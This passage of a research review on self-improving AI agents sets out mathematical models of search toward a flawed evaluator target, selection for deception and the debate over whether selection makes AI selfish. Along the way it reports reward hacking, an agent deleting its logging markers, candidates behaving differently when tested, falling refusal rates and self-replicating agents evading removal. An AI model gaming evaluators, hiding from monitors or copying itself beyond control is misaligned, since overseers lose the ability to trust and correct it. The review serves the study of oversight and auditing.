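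In EvoAudit, an AI agent examines records of past searches and suggests changes to the search method. Wang and colleagues used it to revise the search method A-Evolve. When possible parents tie for the highest score, the revised search picks the one with the fewest losses relative to the starting agent. It accepts a child that scores higher than its parent, or one that scores the same and costs less to run. It also prompts the language model to base its edits on recorded behaviour and preserve what already works.

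| Benchmark and harness | Success rate: start, A-Evolve, revised | Tasks lost: A-Evolve, revised | Search cost: A-Evolve, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 27.4%, 26.3%, 34.0% | 6, 2 | $1,058, $1,071 |
| Banking, Codex | 30.3%, 28.1%, 38.1% | 8, 5 | $1,524, $1,481 |
| Command line, MiniSWE | 65.9%, 68.0%, 71.8% | 2, 2 | $984, $983 |
| Command line, Codex | 69.9%, 68.0%, 73.5% | 3, 1 | $1,254, $1,161 |

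The revised search cost about the same to run, but the audit drew on 16 earlier searches that had cost about $21,300 in total. Each result comes from a single run on the same benchmarks that led to the revisions, so the improvement may be smaller on other benchmarks.

A stricter rule against losses can also reject good agents. Wang and colleagues replayed the acceptance decisions with a rule that required a higher average score and limited the average loss on individual tasks. The best candidate survived in only six of the 16 collections, compared with 15 under the original rules.

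These experiments measured task success, but the same method would work for safety tests. A developer could list the harmful requests that the starting agent refused and check which ones each child still refuses. For AIDE², a similar list would show whether the 12 remaining hacks were old or new. The developer would need to choose parents without using these results.

### Why the directions differ

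The studies measured different behaviours, which may explain much of the disagreement. Less reward hacking can help an agent score well on private data, so selection in AIDE² could favour it. Refusing harmful requests did not help AFlow solve programming problems. Behaviour can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Self-training lowered the success rate of attacks on both R-Zero models, but also their resistance to reward hacking. The final AIDE² agent could therefore hack less than the starting agent and still refuse fewer harmful requests.

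The starting point matters too, because a coding agent that already refuses 99.4% of harmful requests can hardly improve, while one that hacks on 55% of kernel pairs has plenty of room to. But this can't fully explain the difference, since AFlow's refusal rate started at only 36.3% and still fell. The researchers' aims may also play a part, as Shao and colleagues set out to find harm, while Weco AI was presenting its own system.

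It is also unclear whether selection caused the changes. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats this as an open question and says a proper test would need harmless candidates, fixed safety tests, and records of which candidates the search selected and rejected.

One such test would run several searches from the same starting agent, with the same language model writing the changes. Some would select on private scores, some would select on public scores, and some would accept working changes at random. The researchers would measure reward hacking and refusals in every accepted agent and in a sample of rejected ones, without using the results for selection. If behaviour drifted just as much with random acceptance, the cause would probably be the kinds of changes the language model tends to write, not selection. If reward hacking fell under private scores but rose under public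 ones, the choice of score would be the likely cause.

Weco AI could do a smaller version with the agents it already has, by running the kernel test on rejected rewrites and comparing them with accepted rewrites of the same parent. This would help show whether Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote the rewrites, tends to add cautious instructions even when they don't raise the grade. If both groups hacked equally rarely, selection would probably not be the reason for the fall in hacking.

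## Mathematical models of search toward the wrong target

Experiments on self-improving agents have not yet separated the effects of selection from the tendencies of the language model that writes the changes. In a mathematical model, the author sets both what selection rewards and how designs change, and so can trace the effects of each. Two models from 2026 describe what happens when the score that guides a search differs from what people want.

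### Growth regret

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies how quickly a population adapts when its environment changes. In the model, each individual chooses action A with probability f and action B otherwise. With probability p, only the individuals that chose A reproduce; otherwise, only those that chose B do. The outcome is the same for everyone, so a lineage that always chooses the action more likely to succeed dies out the first time the other one succeeds.

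Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of growth per generation, which is highest when f = p. If A succeeds 60% of the time, the best lineage is one in which 60% of individuals choose A. Growth regret is the growth a lineage loses by behaving differently:

regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The regret is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With p = 0.6 and f = 0.4, the regret is 0.081, so the lineage grows about 8% less per generation than the best one. For small errors, doubling the error roughly quadruples the regret.

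Lo and Zhao then suppose that p changes from 0.4 to 0.6 when only one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. In Darwinian evolution, behaviours are fixed, so the rare lineage has to outbreed the rest. In Lamarckian evolution, the other lineage also learns, closing a fraction λ of its remaining gap to the target in each generation and passing the improvement on. In agent-directed evolution, that lineage first generates n variants of itself, and each closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ. An evaluator picks the variant closest to the target, and that variant then learns as before.

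With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, Darwinian evolution takes about 145 generations to cut regret to 1% of its initial value, and Lamarckian evolution takes 22. Agent-directed evolution takes 6.2 generations with one variant, 4.1 with five and 3.9 with ten. In the long run, regret in agent-directed evolution shrinks at the rate

−2 log(1 − λ) + 2G

The first term comes from learning and the second from search. G is the average of −log(1 − ρU), where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. Extra variants always increase G, because the largest number tends to be closer to 1 when there are more of them. But if ρ is below 1, G can't exceed −log(1 − ρ), because even the best variant closes at most a fraction ρ of the gap.

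### What a wrong target changes

The evaluator has known the right answer so far, but Lo and Zhao's Theorem 5 covers one with the wrong target. Search and learning move the agents toward that target exactly as fast as they would have moved them toward the right one, and generating more variants only gets them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Regret measured against the evaluator's target falls to zero, but true regret settles at a positive value.

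For example, suppose the right behaviour is 0.6 but the evaluator's target is 0.8. The table uses Lo and Zhao's settings and assumes the gap shrinks at its geometric average rate in each generation, about 34% with one variant and 51% with ten.

| Generation | Behaviour, 1 variant | Measured regret | True regret | Behaviour, 10 variants | Measured regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
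| 0 | 0.40 | 0.335 | 0.081 | 0.40 | 0.335 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.60 | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.79 | 0.000 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.80 | 0.000 | 0.104 |

Measured performance improves throughout, but true performance improves at first and then declines, because the agents pass the right behaviour on their way to the wrong one. With ten variants, true performance is below its starting level by generation five. With one variant, this takes until generation eight. A check of real outcomes in generation one would have found a large improvement in both searches, so early agreement between the evaluator and reality is weak evidence that the evaluator is right.

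Other errors raise true regret without this delay. If the target were 0.3, true regret would rise from the first generation and eventually more than double.

### When real outcomes correct the error

In Lo and Zhao's model, the evaluator guides search and learning, but reproduction depends on the real environment. The rare lineage that had the right behaviour from the start keeps it and eventually outgrows the agents. Its long-run advantage per generation equals the agents' remaining true regret, which is 0.105 in the example. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would take about 90 generations to reach half the population.

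A smaller error takes longer to correct. If the target were 0.61 instead of 0.8, the advantage would be only 0.0002 and the same recovery would take about 44,000 generations, though the loss per generation would be tiny.

This correction requires a lineage that already has the right behaviour, because the model has no mutation. That lineage must also ignore the evaluator, and real outcomes must determine which lineages reproduce. Most of the searches in the earlier cases don't meet the last condition, because the evaluator also chooses the parents. In the AI CUDA Engineer, for instance, the correction came from outside readers. AIDE² comes closer because it uses private scores to choose parents, but those scores are still a substitute for what people want and can contain errors.

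Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent removed its logging markers, as an example of a search that improved its score without solving the problem. They recommend independent evaluation and say that people must be able to reject changes. They suggest limiting the scale of a search or suspending it if evaluation can't keep up.

In their model, limiting the number of variants would only delay the agents' arrival at the wrong target. Going from ten variants to one cuts the long-run rate by about 42%. An agent that chose its own search effort might also undo the benefit of a slower search, since Lo and Zhao show that an agent trying to minimize costs generates more variants when they become cheaper.

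### A tree of designs

Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves toward the evaluator's target. Harris drops this assumption and builds on the Price equation to ask whether fitness has to rise.

In one model, possible AI designs form an infinite tree, and each program proposes its successors with certain probabilities. People don't control these proposals, but they set each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing power its descendants receive. Unlike biological mutation, which is roughly reversible, this process never returns to an earlier design.

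Fitness need not rise in such a tree. If every program has only one possible successor, there is nothing to choose between, and each successor could be worse than the last. Even with many branches, current fitness can be a poor guide to which branch will win. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent,

g = the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

where Z(s) is the total size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is the lineage's long-run average growth factor, although the limit does not always exist.

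Suppose program X has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program Y has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.2. X's lineage triples at once and then stops growing, so its exponent is 1. Y's lineage has an exponent of 1.2, overtakes X's in the eighth generation, and makes up 91% of their combined population by the twentieth. A monitor that inspected only the highest-scoring candidates would inspect X and miss Y in the first generation. Counting descendants over several generations would reveal the difference, but only after Y's lineage had begun to grow.

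### The locking condition

Harris proves that fitness reaches its maximum if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further copies.

Suppose, for example, that the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 10%. Even for a program of fitness 2, at least a tenth of its offspring are locked copies, so the unlocked population can multiply by at most 1.8 per generation. Locked copies of a program with fitness 1.9 multiply by 1.9, so they outgrow both the unlocked programs and locked copies of less fit designs. The same argument applies to any fitness between 1.8 and 2, so nearly the whole population ends up close to the maximum.

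Under a weaker condition than locking, in which each program has only a fixed chance of producing some successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can fluctuate forever. Locking also does not guarantee a uniformly fit population when fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so fit that its offspring far outnumber all earlier locked copies, even if most of those offspring are useless.

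Never discarding the best candidate in a search is roughly equivalent to locking. The search by Real and colleagues lacks this feature because it removes the oldest network regardless of its accuracy. Locking preserves whatever scores well, including designs that exploit a flaw in the evaluator. If the highest reachable score comes from such a flaw, Harris's theorem implies that the population will converge on designs that exploit it.

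Harris shows that the population's expected usefulness approaches the value associated with maximum fitness, provided that usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness. This convergence may also be little comfort if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, because even a population that was almost entirely good would not be safe enough.

### Selection for capability and deception

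Harris then splits fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

Here f_C is the reward for genuine capability and f_D is the reward for deceiving the people who evaluate the programs. He assumes that programs inherit the two independently and that any level of one can occur with any level of the other. With bounded fitness and locking, selection drives both to their highest reachable values.

Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 points to a design's score and deception up to 3. The maximum is 13, so a population that averages 12.9 must average at least 2.9 points for deception. A search that gets close to the maximum therefore can't leave out deception, even if capability earns most of the points.

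Any score that rises with both qualities, not only their sum, has its maximum where both are highest, as long as one design can combine them. The assumption that the qualities are independent matters more than the choice of a sum, because if deceptive programs were less capable, the highest total might include less deception or none.

A penalty for deception changes the result only if it applies to every deceptive design. Any kind of deceptive design that evaluators never catch keeps its full reward, so selection still favours it, as in the Avida case.

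### Would objective criteria help?

Harris suggests that people could reduce selection for deception by using objective criteria, such as performance on a computational task, instead of human judgment to decide which programs reproduce. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is a good argument for this, because its success depended on what the human judges could see.

But Harris's equations also apply to exploiting automatic evaluators. If f_D stands for the points gained that way, the same proof shows that selection will maximize the exploit. Kernels that reused PyTorch's answers and the harness that got a perfect score for insecure code both passed automatic tests. Harris accepts that objective criteria would not eliminate reward hacking, but claims they could remove the selection pressure for deceiving human evaluators.

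Even this is only partly reassuring, because an exploit aimed at a program can also mislead people. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent removed markers that would have helped both the automatic check and a person reading its log. Some automatic evaluators are also language models, which deceptive text might mislead. Designers could instead use automatic checks to choose the parents and keep human judgment for monitoring, so that fooling people would bring no advantage in selection.

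Harris's model excludes several things that happen in real searches. Its programs do not communicate, respond strategically to people, or change how they design successors as the population changes. They also cannot combine code from different lineages, which the AI CUDA Engineer did. Each program's fitness is fixed, which rules out cases like the one in GenProg where one candidate changed the scores of others. The model tracks average population shares, so a promising lineage never dies out by chance.

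### Natural selection or selective breeding

Neither model shows whether selection would make AI systems selfish. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that it probably would. Boudry and Friederich describe his argument and reply to it in *The Selfish Machine?*.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They vary, they inherit traits because developers build new systems from old ones, and the successful ones spread. Since natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, Hendrycks expects it to produce AI systems that promote their own survival and spread at people's expense, without necessarily intending to.

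His best argument is that competition limits which agents developers can choose. An agent that breaks rules whenever it can get away with it has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus others. If the extra options bring money or military advantage, a developer that insists on the law-abiding agent may lose to one that doesn't.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions also describe dog breeding. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but many breeds became gentle and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Whether selection favours selfishness therefore depends on who controls reproduction and what they want, not just on whether the three conditions hold. Boudry and Friederich call selection under human control domestication and count genetic algorithms as an example, because people decide which systems to launch, change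 or abandon.

They also argue that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and aviation has become much safer under pressure from passengers and regulators. They acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than aviation because it has more uses and its designers understand less about how it works. Domesticated AI systems are also not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to be lethal.

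Both sides agree that blind selection could favour self-preservation and dominance if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. However, they think AI systems intelligent enough to escape human control might plan their own development, in which case selection still would not be blind.

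The table shows how well each side's premises fit different kinds of search.

| Kind of search | What decides which designs reproduce | Whose premises fit better |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, AlphaEvolve and AIDE² | A score and a selection rule that people wrote | Boudry and Friederich |
| Hyperagents, when agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents | A human-written score and an agent-written rule | Mostly Boudry and Friederich |
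| Avida | How fast organisms replicate, apart from rewards and filters that people added | Mostly Hendrycks |
| Companies competing to sell AI systems | Customers, rivals and regulators | Disputed |
| Agents copying themselves without permission | Their success at obtaining computers and avoiding removal | Hendrycks, as both sides accept |

### Can selection deceive a breeder?

The hardest objection for Boudry and Friederich is that an AI system might understand what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. They answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the objection assumes its conclusion. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this.

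In Avida, Ofria's organisms had no plans or hidden motives, but his filter still favoured those that behaved differently during the test. Harris's result also applies to selection under human control, because people set fitness in his model. Breeders can therefore unintentionally select for designs that fool them, even if none of those designs was selfish beforehand. This does not show that the designs would seek power, as Hendrycks fears.

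In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive. In biology, he says, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but a deployed language model gains no such benefit from fooling someone. That may be right for a chatbot, but in a population-based search, a candidate that fools the evaluator can have more descendants. The search therefore supplies the feedback loop that Boudry says is missing.

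Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* continues an argument with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned in 2026 about AI systems that can evolve. According to Boudry, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without human control. They object that people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and somewhat risky, but points out that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) also argues that uncontrolled evolution is further off than the three researchers suggest. Boudry nevertheless supports the researchers' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

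The comparison with dogs is less reassuring when an automatic evaluator selects the AI designs. A dog breeder can notice a bad trait that nobody had thought to test for, but an automatic evaluator measures only what it was programmed to measure. A search can fit Boudry and Friederich's definition of domestication even if nobody looks at most of the candidates.

### Scheduling checks and controlling copies

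The models can help decide when to audit a search. In the example with the wrong target, the search with ten variants moved the agents past the right behaviour in one generation, and the search with one variant did so in two. An audit every five generations would have come too late in both searches. Auditing each time the measured score improves by a set amount would be better, because faster searches would be audited sooner. Each audit should measure real outcomes as directly as possible, since rerunning the evaluator would only confirm that the agents were approaching its target.

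The dispute about selfishness suggests a different measurement, how much control candidates have over their own reproduction. A monitor could record every copy of a candidate and which program authorized it, and raise an alarm if a candidate itself started a copy or changed the rule for choosing parents. This could give early warning that a search was moving from the kind Boudry and Friederich describe toward the kind Hendrycks fears, but it would not detect a hack that wins under the normal rules.

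Neither model estimates how likely any of this is, because neither uses data from a real search to set its parameters. Lo and Zhao also reduce behaviour to a single probability and keep the evaluator, the agents' ability to learn and the amount of search the same in every generation. Self-improving agents might get better at improving themselves, which would leave less time for checks than their model suggests.

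The model may also understate the danger of a larger search, because it assumes the wrong target is present from the start. In a real search, a candidate first has to find the flaw in the evaluator. If each variant had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding it, a search of ten generations would find it about 1% of the time with one variant per generation and about 10% of the time with ten. A smaller search might therefore avoid the wrong behaviour altogether, rather than only reaching it later.
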